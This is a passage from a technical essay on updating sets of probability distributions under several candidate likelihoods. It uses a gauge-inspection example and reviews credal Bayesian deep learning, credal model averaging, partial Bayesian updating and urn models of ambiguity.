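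For the gauge, equal prior weights become 0.273, 0.354 and 0.373 after the four readings. The averaged chance of a high reading is 0.273 × 0.765 + 0.354 × 0.618 + 0.373 × 0.558 = 0.636. To end with equal weights, an inspector would have to start from 0.40, 0.31 and 0.29. The average of 0.636 is a single number, as precise as law 2's 0.618, and it doesn't show that the laws' predictions range from 0.558 to 0.765.

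The result requires every marginal likelihood to be positive and finite. A likelihood that gives the data probability zero has no posterior, so the analyst drops it.

When the likelihoods do not share a parameter, the analyst can treat the pair (s, θ) as the unknown, as Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin do. The analyst then pairs each posterior with its own likelihood and averages the predictive distributions with the same weights vₛ. Averaging the posteriors and the likelihoods separately gives a wrong answer. With equal prior weights, the averaged posterior probability of a good batch is 0.731, and the averaged chances of a high reading are 0.690 for a good batch and 0.383 for a bad one. Combining these gives a high reading a probability of 0.607, but the correct value is 0.636. The error arises because law 1 gives both the highest chance of a high reading from a good batch and the highest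 posterior probability that the batch is good.

When priors and likelihoods both vary, weighting them independently cannot reach every point of the hull, because each pair's weight is then a product. With two priors and two likelihoods, for example, independent weights cannot put half the total on the first prior with the first likelihood and half on the second prior with the second likelihood. The bounds on probabilities are still correct, because putting all the weight on one prior and one likelihood reaches each vertex.

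The hull's main weakness is that, by the same formula, the marginal likelihoods determine where a given set of weights lands in the hull but don't affect the hull itself. Suppose the inspector adds a fourth law under which the gauge reads high 10% of the time whatever the state of the batch. Its marginal likelihood is 0.0009, and the observed readings are 83 times as probable under law 3. But adding it still reduces the lower bound on the probability that the next reading is high from 0.558 to 0.10. Avoiding this requires a limit on the weights or a rule for dropping likelihoods from the set.

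### Averaging whole samples and averaging single readings

The derivation multiplies each law's probabilities across all the readings to get the probability of the whole sample, then averages these whole-sample probabilities over the laws. Averaging the laws first and then multiplying can give a result outside the hull.

Suppose the inspector lists only laws 1 and 3, weights them equally and takes two readings, one high and one low.

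| | Probability of the readings if the batch is good | Probability of the readings if the batch is bad | Posterior probability of a good batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law 1 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.500 |
| Law 3 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.490 |
| Averaging the two rows above | 0.20 | 0.205 | 0.494 |
| Averaging the chances first | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275 | 0.480 |

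The last row describes a gauge that reads high with probability 0.7 on a good batch and 0.35 on a bad one. This law isn't on the list. A gauge would also behave this way if it followed law 1 or law 3, picked at random before each reading. An inspector who finds such a gauge plausible should either add this law to the list or allow the likelihood to change between observations, which requires different bounds.

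The same mistake can happen when data arrive in stages. Suppose the inspector has fitted all three laws to the first four readings, and a fifth reading is low. Updating each posterior with its own law gives probabilities of 0.800, 0.573 and 0.525 for a good batch. If the inspector keeps only the hull of the three posteriors and updates every vertex with every law, the probabilities range from 0.257 to 0.928. The lower figure comes from using law 3 for the first four readings and law 1 for the fifth, which is impossible if one law produced all the data. An analyst who assumes a fixed likelihood should therefore keep each fit labelled with its likelihood and take the hull only when reporting.

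Caprio, Chen and colleagues study the operation that applies every likelihood to every distribution in a set and then takes the convex hull. They warn that repeating it with the same data counts the evidence again each time, so it is not sequential learning. Under law 2, using the four readings twice would raise the probability of a good batch from 0.728 to 0.878.

To predict several future readings, the inspector should compute the joint prediction under each law and then take the hull. The chance that the next two readings are both high is 0.605 under law 1, 0.400 under law 2 and 0.314 under law 3. Squaring the bounds for one reading would give 0.311 to 0.585, which excludes the value under law 1. Squaring fails because the readings are independent only once the state of the batch is known.

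### Evidence when a hypothesis has several likelihoods

Halpern and Pucella, in *Evidence with Uncertain Likelihoods*, arrived at a similar procedure from a different question. They ask how strongly an observation supports each hypothesis when the observer may have no prior probabilities. They use Glenn Shafer's measure, in which the weight of evidence for a hypothesis is the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, divided by the sum of the observation's probabilities under all the hypotheses. The weights sum to one, but they are not probabilities of the hypotheses. To get a posterior, the observer multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its weight and rescales. With two hypotheses and an even prior, the posterior equals the weight, so 0.941, 0.728 and 0.580 are also the weights of evidence for a good batch under the three gauge laws.

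In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each give a coin to Zoe, who picks one and tosses it. Bob's coin is fair. Alice has two coins, one double-headed and one that lands heads three quarters of the time, and she chooses which to give Zoe. An onlooker, Charlie, knows all this but not which coin Alice or Zoe chose. Charlie sees the coin land heads and wants to know how strongly this supports the hypothesis that the coin was Alice's.

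The obvious approach, splitting "Alice's coin" into one hypothesis for each of her two coins, counts Alice twice and Bob once. The probabilities of heads are 1 for the double-headed coin, 3/4 for the biased coin and 1/2 for Bob's, which gives weights of 4/9, 1/3 and 2/9. Alice's two weights add up to 7/9. If she had certainly handed over the double-headed coin, the weight for her coin would be only 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. So the double counting makes heads stronger evidence for Alice's coin when that coin might be less likely to land heads.

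The error carries over to the posterior. If the prior probability of Alice's coin is 0.01, treating 7/9 as the weight for her coin gives a posterior of 7/205, or 0.034. The correct value depends on how the 0.01 divides between her two coins, and ranges from 0.0149 if all of it goes to the biased coin to 0.0198 if all of it goes to the double-headed one. No division gives 0.034, although Halpern and Pucella write that a particular and unreasonable one does.

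They keep a complete analysis for each likelihood that Alice's coin might have. If the prior probability of Alice's coin is α, its posterior probability is either 2α/(1 + α) or 3α/(2 + α), which is 2/3 or 3/5 when α = 1/2. Charlie reports both values or the range between them. Splitting the hypothesis into Alice's two possible coins gives the same bounds if Charlie considers every division of the prior between them. Each division corresponds to a choice of weights in the convex hull.

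Halpern and Pucella also prove that splitting works only when every combination of likelihoods is possible. Suppose Bob also has two coins, with chances of heads of 1/2 and 1/3. If Alice and Bob choose independently, there are four possible pairs of likelihoods, and with an even prior a single head gives a posterior between 0.600 and 0.750 for Alice's coin. Now suppose they agree beforehand that Zoe gets either the double-headed coin and the fair coin, or the two biased coins. Only two pairs are possible, and the posterior is 0.667 or 0.692. Splitting the hypotheses can't represent this agreement, because it allows all four pairs. Their more practical example is a robot whose distance sensor came from one of two factories, so its likelihoods are either all those of the first factory or all those of the second.

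The gauge laws are linked in this way because each is a pair of chances. If any of the three good-batch chances could go with any of the three bad-batch chances, there would be nine laws, and the lower bound on the probability that the next reading is high would fall from 0.558 to 0.538. The new minimum combines law 3's chance for a good batch with law 2's chance for a bad one. Listing the likelihoods as complete models excludes such combinations when they are implausible.

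### Credal Bayesian deep learning

Caprio, Dutta and colleagues applied the procedure to neural networks. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of a single value for each. In credal Bayesian deep learning, the analyst specifies K priors for the weights and S likelihoods. For classification, each likelihood corresponds to a network architecture, which determines how the network computes class probabilities from the weights and the input. For the priors, they suggest, as an example, normal distributions centred at negative, zero and positive values, each with a variance of 3 or 7. Combining these six priors with three architectures would give the analyst 18 networks to fit.

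The exact posterior P can't be computed for a network of realistic size, so each fit is an approximation. They use variational inference, which searches a family of simple distributions, such as normals, for the member Q that minimises KL(Q, P). They apply a second approximation to each predictive distribution before taking the hull.

Caprio, Dutta and colleagues point out that several different posteriors can have the same closest approximation in the simple family, in which case the credal set collapses to one distribution and understates the uncertainty. Suppose two fits give normal posteriors for a pair of weights, each with mean 0 and variance 1, but the correlation between the weights is 0.9 in the first fit and −0.9 in the second. The common "mean-field" family, which Caprio, Dutta and colleagues use in their experiments, treats all weights as independent. The best approximation in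 that family is the same for both posteriors, with variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 for each weight. If a prediction depends on the sum of the weights, the exact variances of the sum are 3.8 and 0.2, but both approximations give 0.38.

Caprio, Dutta and colleagues call a complete collapse highly unlikely in practice. A partial collapse, where the approximations are merely closer together than the exact posteriors, would also make the hull too small and would be harder to notice. As remedies, they suggest choosing a different simple family, measuring closeness differently, or using another method, such as the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the posterior's peak. They also cite conditions under which the approximate posteriors converge to the true law as data accumulate, but this cannot happen for the wrong models on the list, because they do not contain that law.

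Caprio, Dutta and colleagues also assume that all K × S approximations are vertices of the hull, and they leave a method for checking this to future work. An approximation that is not a vertex does not change the bounds, so fitting it is unnecessary computation.

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) estimates that the method needs about as much as an ensemble of Bayesian neural networks, and describes this as a significant limit on practical use. Prediction is also slow, because each network has to average over many draws of its weights. Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin speed it up by replacing the Bayesian networks with evidential networks, which output the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities, so that a simple formula gives the prediction. They keep one prior and vary the likelihood,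 then take the convex hull as before. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, they compared this method with a restricted version of credal Bayesian deep learning that had one prior and three likelihoods, each using a different activation function (the nonlinear step inside a network). The evidential version had competitive accuracy on clean images and computed class probabilities with less computation. The comparison did not test how much protection several likelihoods give.

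### What the experiments varied

Caprio, Dutta and colleagues tested their method on image classification, predicting a racing car's path, and controlling an artificial pancreas. In each case they compared it with an ensemble that averages the same kind of networks into one distribution. Only one part of the pancreas test varied the likelihood.

The image tests used one architecture, and therefore one likelihood, so they cannot show whether using several likelihoods helps. Their four priors came from different random seeds, so they differed by chance, not because they represented rival views. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* also criticises the method for setting its priors by random initialisation.

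The tests checked whether reported uncertainty rises as images become more corrupted. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is zero for a certain outcome and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty, which is inherent in the data, as the smallest entropy in the hull. They define epistemic uncertainty, which is due to lack of knowledge, as the gap between the smallest and largest entropies. For the gauge's next reading, the entropies are 0.79 bits under law 1, 0.96 under law 2 and 0.99 under law 3. The interval of probabilities excludes 0.5, so the largest entropy in the hull is law 3's. The aleatoric uncertainty is therefore 0.79 bits and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.20 bits.

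On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the four networks were 89% to 90% accurate. As random noise in the images rose from low to high, the method's aleatoric measure rose from 0.066 to 0.102, while the ensemble's fell from 0.065 to 0.055. The epistemic measure rose from 0.145 to 0.176 for the method and from 0.012 to 0.016 for the ensemble. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues conclude that their method separates the two kinds of uncertainty better. However, they measured entropy for the credal set and variance for the ensemble, which they acknowledge are fundamentally different quantities. The opposite aleatoric trends could therefore come from the choice of measure as much as from the hull.

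The label "aleatoric" is also doubtful, because the smallest entropy comes from the most confident member, which may be wrong. If law 3 is true and the batch is bad, the next reading is a coin toss with an entropy of 1 bit, but the gauge's aleatoric figure is 0.79 bits.

The racing test used a simulator of small autonomous cars, with 34,686 training examples. The networks again shared one architecture and differed only in their seeds. Each method used a car's recent positions to predict regions that should contain the car's future positions with a stated probability. The table shows how often the regions contained those positions.

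| Stated probability | Ensemble, single steps | Credal set, single steps | Ensemble, whole path | Credal set, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.962 | 0.992 | 0.638 | 0.914 |
| 0.95 | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.826 | 0.948 |
| 0.99 | 0.992 | 0.997 | 0.937 | 0.979 |

For whole paths the improvement is large. For single steps the ensemble's coverage already exceeded the stated probability, so the credal set's higher coverage there is more caution than the user asked for. The size of the regions also matters, because a larger region covers more. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues take the union of the separate networks' regions, which they describe as more conservative than the ensemble's.

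They also trained the networks on cars following the centre, left and right of the track and tested them on the optimal racing line, which curves more. At a stated probability of 0.90, single-step coverage was 0.979 for the credal set and 0.919 for the ensemble. This is evidence that the set helps when conditions change, though the networks differed in their random seeds and shared one likelihood.

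The pancreas test used simulated patients. The networks predicted blood glucose, and a controller used the predictions to choose insulin doses. The training data contained no meals, but the patients ate during the test. The outcome was the fraction of time glucose was below 70 or above 300 mg/dl, and the table shows how much the credal set reduced this fraction relative to the ensemble. In one version the four networks differed only in their seeds, while in the other they shared a seed and had layers of 10, 20, 30 or 40 units, which makes four likelihoods.

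| Stated probability | Four seeds (priors) | Four widths (likelihoods) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 3.5% | −3.8% |
| 0.99 | 5.2% | 4.4% |

With varied priors, the credal set did better at all three levels. With varied likelihoods, it barely reduced unsafe time at 0.90, reduced it by 4.4% at 0.99, and increased it by 3.8% at 0.95. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues summarise the results as showing that more conservative predictions respect the safety limits better, but the result at 0.95 contradicts this. The percentages have no error margins, so the changes may be no larger than the variation between runs. The four widths are also a narrow test of misspecification, because they change the curves the network can represent but not the assumed shape of the errors.

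In *probly*, a paper on a software package for uncertainty methods, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) describe the existing implementations of these methods as scattered across research repositories, with undocumented settings and questionable reproducibility. One test in their benchmark, which bears on what a convex hull adds, let classifiers decline to label the images they were least sure of. A single ordinary network was highly competitive, and the methods that beat it included some that use credal sets and some that use distributions over predictions. Hofman and colleagues infer that, for this task, how an analyst builds the group of networks matters more than how the analyst represents their disagreement.

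## Letting the data narrow the set

The hull of the separate fits keeps every likelihood on the list, including any that the readings contradict. The inspector can narrow the hull by limiting how unequal the prior weights on the likelihoods may be, or by dropping the likelihoods that gave the readings too little probability.

### Why the full hull never learns which law is right

Suppose the inspector keeps testing the same batch until there are 40 readings, 30 high and 10 low.

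| | Posterior probability of a good batch | Chance that the next reading is high | Marginal likelihood, relative to law 2's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law 1 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.95 |
| Law 2 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 1 |
| Law 3 | 0.962 | 0.596 | 0.18 |

The readings are less than a fifth as probable under law 3 as under law 2, yet law 3 still sets the lower bound. The interval for the probability of a high reading runs from 0.596 to 0.800, about as wide as it was after four readings (0.558 to 0.765). The batch is now almost certainly good under all three fits, but the laws still differ on how often a good batch reads high, and the hull cannot reduce that difference.

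The reason is that the hull allows any model weights after the data, at every sample size, since some prior weights lead to each choice. To finish with a weight of 0.9 on law 3 after the 40 readings, and the rest split equally between the other two laws, an inspector has to start with 0.98 on law 3. To finish with the same weights after 400 readings, 300 of them high, the inspector has to start with a weight on law 3 within four billionths of 1. Nobody would defend such a prior, but the hull includes its result.

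*Unreliable Probabilities and Statistical Learning* (Cattaneo, 2014) describes a set of distributions as a group of Bayesian agents who decide by unanimity and otherwise do not interact. The agent who trusts law 3 has predicted badly but keeps the same veto as the others. The marginal likelihoods measure how well each agent predicted, which the unanimity rule ignores. Cattaneo's *Fuzzy Probabilities Based on the Likelihood Function* says the main advantage of ranking models by their likelihood is that it can use all the information in the data. *Vague Credence* discusses a related philosophical objection to imprecise probabilities, called the "inductive learning problem".

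### Bounding the prior weights

The first remedy is to give every law a minimum prior weight, say 0.1. The allowed weights then form a triangle whose corners give one law 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The extreme predictions come from these corners, so the inspector needs only three calculations.

After four readings, the lower bound comes from the corner that favours law 3. Multiplying the prior weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 by the marginal likelihoods 0.0544, 0.0707 and 0.0745, then rescaling, gives posterior weights of 0.075, 0.098 and 0.826. The prediction is

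0.075 × 0.765 + 0.098 × 0.618 + 0.826 × 0.558 = 0.580.

The corner that favours law 1 gives the upper bound, 0.720. After 40 readings, the same prior weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 become 0.280, 0.294 and 0.426, because the data have cut law 3 down. The lower bound is now

0.280 × 0.800 + 0.294 × 0.700 + 0.426 × 0.596 = 0.684,

and the upper bound is 0.784. The width has fallen from 0.14 to 0.10, while the width of the full hull has hardly changed.

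Bounded weights also limit the effect of a bad law on the list. Adding the law with a constant 10% chance of a high reading reduced the full hull's lower bound to 0.10. If each of the four laws has a prior weight of at least 0.1, the lower bound is 0.581.

The choice of minimum is a judgment. With 0.01 in place of 0.1, the interval after 40 readings runs from 0.611 to 0.799, almost as wide as the full hull. But a smaller minimum mostly delays the learning. It raises the largest prior odds of one law against another from 8 to 98, and at this frequency of high readings, about 57 more readings offset that increase when comparing laws 3 and 2. A minimum of exactly zero brings back the full hull, however many readings are taken.

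### Credal model averaging

Bayesian model averaging combines the predictions of several models, weighting each by its posterior probability. *Credal model averaging* (Corani and Zaffalon, 2008) replaces the single prior over the models with a set of priors. Its models are naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent once the class is known. When the most probable class depends on the prior, the method returns several classes.

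*Credal Model Averaging for classification* (Corani and Mignatti, 2014) applies the idea to logistic regressions that predict where Alpine marmots dig burrows. The data cover 9,429 cells of 10 by 10 metres in a valley in northern Italy, and 436 of the cells contain burrows. Each of the 64 subsets of six covariates, such as altitude and slope, defines a model. If each covariate is included independently with probability θ, a model with j covariates has prior probability θʲ(1 − θ)⁶⁻ʲ. Ordinary averaging fixes θ, often at 0.5, which makes all the models equally probable a priori.

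The credal version lets θ range from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the smallest and largest results. Corani and Mignatti exclude 0 and 1 because a model with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, regardless of the data. Their bound is much looser than the gauge's minimum of 0.1. At θ = 0.05, the model with no covariates has a prior probability of 0.74 and the model with all six has about 0.00000002.

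They tried three sets of priors. In the first, all the covariates share one θ. In the second, each covariate has its own θ between 0.05 and 0.95, which allows many more priors. The third narrows these ranges to the span of opinions from three experts on the species. With all 9,429 cells, every method gave four of the six covariates a probability of 1.00 of belonging in the model, but the results for the other two were less clear.

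| | Ordinary averaging, θ = 0.5 | Shared θ | Separate θ | Expert ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soil cover | 0.97 | 0.66 to 1.00 | 0.55 to 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Curvature of the ground | 0.02 | 0.00 to 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.39 | 0.00 to 0.03 |

Even with thousands of observations, the wide sets leave considerable doubt about both covariates. The expert ranges remove nearly all of that doubt without requiring a single prior.

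Corani and Mignatti trained the models on samples of 30 to 1,500 cells, 30 times for each size, and predicted whether 1,000 other cells contained burrows. With a shared θ, the credal version declined to choose between presence and absence in 2% to 8% of cells. Ordinary averaging was about 60% accurate in those cells and more than 90% accurate in the rest. With separate θs, the credal version declined more often, and ordinary averaging was about 70% accurate in the cells where it did. *Robust Bayesian model averaging for the analysis of presence–absence data* (Corani and Mignatti, 2015) covers several data sets and again reports that ordinary averaging was close to random guessing where the answer depends on the prior.

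Two things weaken the contrast. First, burrows are so rare that always predicting absence would be right in 95% of cells, so accuracy above 90% is not impressive. Second, the credal version makes no prediction exactly when its interval includes 0.5. The averaged probability in such a cell is often near 0.5 too, so we should expect low accuracy there. Corani and Mignatti answer that analysts can hardly identify these cells from the averaged probabilities alone, and that without the credal version they would have to rerun the averaging under many priors.

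Whether declining to decide improves the score depends on the value given to an undecided answer. Corani and Mignatti value "presence or absence" at either 0.65 or 0.8 of a correct answer. At 0.65, declining beats a guess that is right 60% of the time by 0.05, a gain of at most 0.004 over all the cells. The version with separate θs declines where guessing is right about 70% of the time, so declining lowers its score at 0.65 and raises it at 0.8. Except in the smallest samples, it came last of the three credal versions at 0.65 and first at 0.8. Both scores treat all errors as equally bad, although missing a burrow probably matters more than a false alarm.

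Mignatti, Corani and Rizzoli (2012), in *Credal Model Averaging*, did the same for linear regression, using simulated data and 38 records of an ibex population. The intervals generally shrank as data accumulated, and wider intervals tended to go with larger errors in the ordinary average. The correlation was modest, as one would expect, since noise and parameter uncertainty also cause errors. The midpoint of the interval predicted no better than the ordinary average, so the interval is useful as a warning of possible error. Mignatti and colleagues stress that the intervals lack the coverage of a confidence interval, because they measure only sensitivity to the prior over models.

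### Dropping implausible likelihoods

The second remedy keeps a likelihood only if its marginal likelihood is at least a fraction α of the best one. After four readings, law 3 has the best marginal likelihood, and those of laws 1 and 2 are 0.73 and 0.95 times as large. After 40 readings, law 2 has the best marginal likelihood, and those of laws 1 and 3 are 0.95 and 0.18 times as large.

| | After 3 highs in 4 | After 30 highs in 40 |
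|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | All three laws: 0.558 to 0.765 | All three laws: 0.596 to 0.800 |
| α = 0.5 | All three laws: 0.558 to 0.765 | Laws 1 and 2: 0.700 to 0.800 |
| α = 0.8 | Laws 2 and 3: 0.558 to 0.618 | Laws 1 and 2: 0.700 to 0.800 |
| α = 1 | Law 3: 0.558 | Law 2: 0.700 |

With α = 0.8, the inspector drops law 1 after four readings and restores it after 40. The more lenient α = 0.5 keeps all the laws until there is more evidence, and then gives the same answer.

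Law 1 returns to the set only if the inspector tests every law on the list against all the readings each time. If the inspector discards law 1 for good after four readings, only laws 2 and 3 are left to compare at the 40th. Law 3 then fails, and the answer is the single value 0.700. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, calls this a primacy effect, in which early information has a lasting influence because of what it eliminated.

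The ends of the table are the two standard rules for updating a set of distributions. Full Bayesian updating (α = 0) applies Bayes' rule to every member. Maximum-likelihood updating (α = 1) applies it only to the members that gave the observed event the highest probability. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1991) derives a rule of this kind from axioms about preferences. Kovach objects to both rules because the first treats good and bad predictors alike and the second discards a model that predicted almost as well as the best.

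Kovach's alternative, partial Bayesian updating, keeps a distribution π after an event A if

π(A) ≥ ρ(A) × max μ(A),

where the maximum is over every μ in the set and the threshold ρ(A), between 0 and 1, may depend on the event. Bayes' rule then applies to each distribution that passes. Kovach shows that people who judge bets by their worst case update in this way if, besides some standard conditions, they meet two requirements. Anyone who would have planned to take a bet over a sure payment should A happen must not prefer the sure payment once it has. And anyone who keeps one distribution must also keep every distribution that gave A a higher probability. The second condition rules out a rival method that shrinks the whole set towards its most likely members. In Kovach's example, that method discards a distribution that gave the event probability 0.80 and keeps one that gave it 0.65.

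Kovach tests every distribution in the convex set, not just those on a list, so the data narrow the allowed weights gradually instead of removing a law all at once. For the gauge, at a threshold of 0.8 after four readings, law 1 fails on its own, but a prior with weight 0.68 on law 1 and 0.32 on law 2 gives the readings probability 0.0596, which just passes. The interval is therefore 0.558 to 0.710, compared with 0.558 to 0.618 when the inspector drops law 1 from the list. After 40 readings, Kovach's interval is 0.694 to 0.800.

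Partial updating always gives a set between those from full updating and maximum-likelihood updating, but it can lead to a choice that neither supports. In one of Kovach's examples, someone learns that a ball drawn from an urn is either red or blue. Full updating leaves the probability of red between 0.25 and 0.75, and maximum-likelihood updating makes it exactly 0.5, so under either rule a cautious bettor has no reason to prefer one colour. Partial updating with a threshold of 0.5 gives a range of 0.30 to 0.75. The worst-case probability is then 0.30 for red and 0.25 for blue, so the bettor chooses red.

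*Learning with imprecise probabilities as model selection and averaging* (Moral Callejón, 2019) places many such methods in one framework with two levels of parameters. The analyst has only imprecise information about the top level, and an ordinary Bayesian prior for the lower level given the top one. After updating both on the data, the analyst narrows the set at the top level with a model selection step that uses decision rules for imprecise probabilities. In the gauge example, the law is the top level and the state of the batch is the lower one. The inspector averages over the two states within each law as usual, and needs a threshold or a bound only to choose among the laws.

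### What a threshold costs

A strict threshold gives false confidence in small samples. Three highs and a low are only 1.4 times as probable under law 3 as under law 1. That is very weak evidence, yet at α = 0.8 it removes law 1 and cuts the width of the interval from 0.21 to 0.06. If law 1 is true and the batch is good, four readings contain two or three highs 56% of the time, and the inspector then drops the true law. At α = 0.5, the inspector drops it only when there are two highs, which happens 15% of the time.

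The marginal likelihood also depends on the prior within each model. If the inspector gives a good batch a prior probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5, law 1's ratio after four readings rises from 0.73 to 0.88. Law 1 is then back in the set at α = 0.8, and the interval becomes 0.576 to 0.784. The upper bound was 0.618 before, and most of its increase comes from readmitting law 1.

Continuous parameters make the problem worse. Suppose a model has an unknown mean, 100 measurements with variance 1 and a normal prior centred near the data. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 10 to 100 changes the posterior standard deviation by less than 0.01%, but it divides the marginal likelihood by about 10. A model could therefore fail the threshold only because its prior was vaguer than its rivals'. Corani and Mignatti avoid parameter priors by approximating the marginal likelihood with the Bayesian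 information criterion, which combines the best fit with a penalty for each parameter. Bounded model weights also depend on the parameter priors, since they use the same marginal likelihoods, but a moderate change in a marginal likelihood moves the bounds smoothly and never removes a model.

Heyen (2014), in *Learning under Ambiguity*, raises a different objection, this one to a model by the economists Epstein and Schneider that retests all the initial priors after each observation. Heyen compares two urns, each holding a white ball, a black ball and a third ball that is either white or black. A fair coin decided the color of the third ball in the first urn. Nobody knows how the third ball in the second urn was chosen, so the set contains every prior for its color. An ambiguity-averse person prefers known odds to unknown ones, and here judges a bet by its worst case. Before any draw, a bet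 that pays 1 if a black ball is drawn is worth 1/2 on the first urn and 1/3 on the second, so this person prefers the first.

Now one ball is drawn from each urn and replaced, and both are black. For the first urn, the probability that the third ball is black rises to 2/3, and the bet is worth 5/9. For the second urn with α = 4/5, the person discards every prior that gave the third ball less than a 3/5 chance of being black. Among the remaining priors, the lowest posterior probability is 3/4, so the worst case for the bet is 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/12. That is more than 5/9, so the person now prefers the urn with unknown odds, even though the evidence from both urns was the same.

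In this urn the reversal occurs only with a threshold above 1/2, but Heyen proves that for any positive α, there is an urn with enough unknown balls, and a run of draws, that produces the reversal.

Heyen suspected that the same thing could happen when the threshold removes likelihoods, and the gauge is an example. A bet returns 1 if the next reading is low. Before the data, an inspector who uses the worst of the three laws values it at 0.450, and one who weights the laws equally values it at 0.467. After three highs and a low, the first inspector drops law 1 at α = 0.8 and values the bet at 0.382, more than the second inspector's 0.364, even though the first is meant to be more cautious. Testing the whole hull avoids this reversal at α = 0.8, because the equal weighting passes, but does not avoid it at thresholds above about 0.92.

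One reply, which Kovach uses to defend reversals of preference, is that a person who learns that some theories predicted badly has good reason to trust the rest. Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating*, also accepts that the choice fits ambiguity aversion once one grants the beliefs behind it. The fault lies in the updating that produced those beliefs. Someone who starts with the second urn's prior probabilities between 1/4 and 3/4 has a worst case of 0.417 for the bet on black, while someone who allows every prior is more cautious, with a worst case of 0.333. After one black ball, the worst cases are 0.524 and 0.583, so the person who allowed every prior is now less cautious. An extreme prior can fit a few observations best and so rule out the moderate ones. This is a serious defect for robust analysis, because adding possibilities to the set can make the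 conclusion more confident.

Heyen proposes two repairs. One protects a core of priors from rejection. The other, which Heyen prefers, rejects no priors but excludes from the initial set any that put all their probability on one answer. For the gauge, the second repair means giving each law a minimum weight. Under full updating, a larger set of weights always gives an interval at least as wide, so no such reversal can occur.

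Both bounded weights and a fixed threshold still fail in the long run if the truth lies between the laws. Suppose good batches read high 75% of the time, and the inspector sees 3,000 highs in 4,000 readings. Law 2 is closer to this frequency than law 1 by 0.0012 per reading in Kullback-Leibler divergence, so the 4,000 readings are 130 times as probable under law 2. With a minimum weight of 0.1, the interval shrinks to between 0.700 and 0.706. With a threshold of 0.5, the inspector drops law 1 after about 570 readings and reports 0.700. The full hull, from 0.6 to 0.8, still contains the true value.

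*Bayesian learning with multiple priors and nonvanishing ambiguity* offers a different selection rule. In the long run, it eliminates only the priors whose average divergence from the truth exceeds the smallest one available by more than a margin set by a "stubbornness" parameter. Because the comparison is per observation, a small disadvantage does not build up with more data. Applied to the gauge with a margin of 0.01 per reading, the same idea would eventually remove law 3, whose disadvantage is 0.044, and keep laws 1 and 2 however many readings there were. The interval would settle at 0.70 to 0.80, which contains 0.75.

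## When the likelihood may change between observations

So far the inspector has assumed that one unknown law produced all the readings. But temperature, wear or a change of operator could put a real gauge under law 1 for one reading and law 3 for the next, and the inspector may know nothing about the pattern. The likelihood then varies between readings, and any law on the list may have produced any reading.

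### The gauge with a varying law

Each reading multiplies the odds on a good batch by a factor that depends on the law in force.

| | Law 1 | Law 2 | Law 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reading | 4 | 1.75 | 1.2 |
| Low reading | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The inspector finds the lowest possible odds by taking the smallest factor for each reading separately, using law 3 for every high and law 1 for every low. Three highs and a low then give 1.2³ × 0.25 = 0.432. The largest factors give 4³ × 0.8 = 51.2. Starting from even odds, the posterior probability of a good batch is therefore between 0.432/1.432 = 0.302 and 51.2/52.2 = 0.981. Adding averages of the laws does not change these bounds, because the ratio of two averages lies between the smallest and largest of the separate ratios.

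With 40 readings in the same proportion, the inspector raises both odds to the tenth power.

| | One fixed law | Varying law |
|---|---|---|
| Good batch, after 3 highs in 4 | 0.580 to 0.941 | 0.302 to 0.981 |
| Good batch, after 30 highs in 40 | 0.962 to 1.000 | 0.0002 to 1.000 |
| Next reading high, after 3 highs in 4 | 0.558 to 0.765 | 0.381 to 0.789 |
| Next reading high, after 30 highs in 40 | 0.596 to 0.800 | 0.200 to 0.800 |

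More data made the answer worse. To get the lower bound, we have to assume that the gauge was least informative every time it read high and most informative every time it read low. That coincidence becomes harder to believe with each reading, but this doesn't affect the bounds.

The interval would eventually close on a good batch only if more than 88% of the readings were high, and on a bad batch only if fewer than 14% were. Every law on the list gives a frequency of high readings between 20% and 80%, so if the list is right, the interval does not close on either answer in the long run. Yet the long-run frequency is enough to identify the batch, because a good batch reads high at least 60% of the time and a bad one at most 50%, whatever the sequence of laws.

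### Urns that change between draws

In *Learning Under Ambiguity*, Epstein and Schneider (2007) built a model that uses this information. They start with three urns, each holding five balls that are black or white. In all three, a fair coin decides the colour of one ball, the "coin ball".

- In the known urn, two of the other four balls are black and two are white.
- In the unknown urn, the other four include at least one ball of each colour, and nobody says more than that.
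- In the changing urn, the same rule applies, but a new administrator replaces the four balls before every draw, without knowing what earlier administrators did. The coin ball stays the same.

Suppose a person judges bets by the worst case and sees many draws. In the known urn, the draws reveal the colour of the coin ball. In the unknown urn, they reveal only the overall share of black balls. A share of 60% could mean a black coin ball and two other black balls, or a white coin ball and three other black balls. The share never changes, so it is all a bettor needs. In the changing urn, the person can learn the colour of the coin ball, but past draws give no information about the next administrator's choice. The table gives the lowest probability that the next ball is black, if the person treats every permitted composition as possible.

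| | Before any draw | After one black ball | After many draws, 60% of them black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known urn | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Unknown urn | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Changing urn | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

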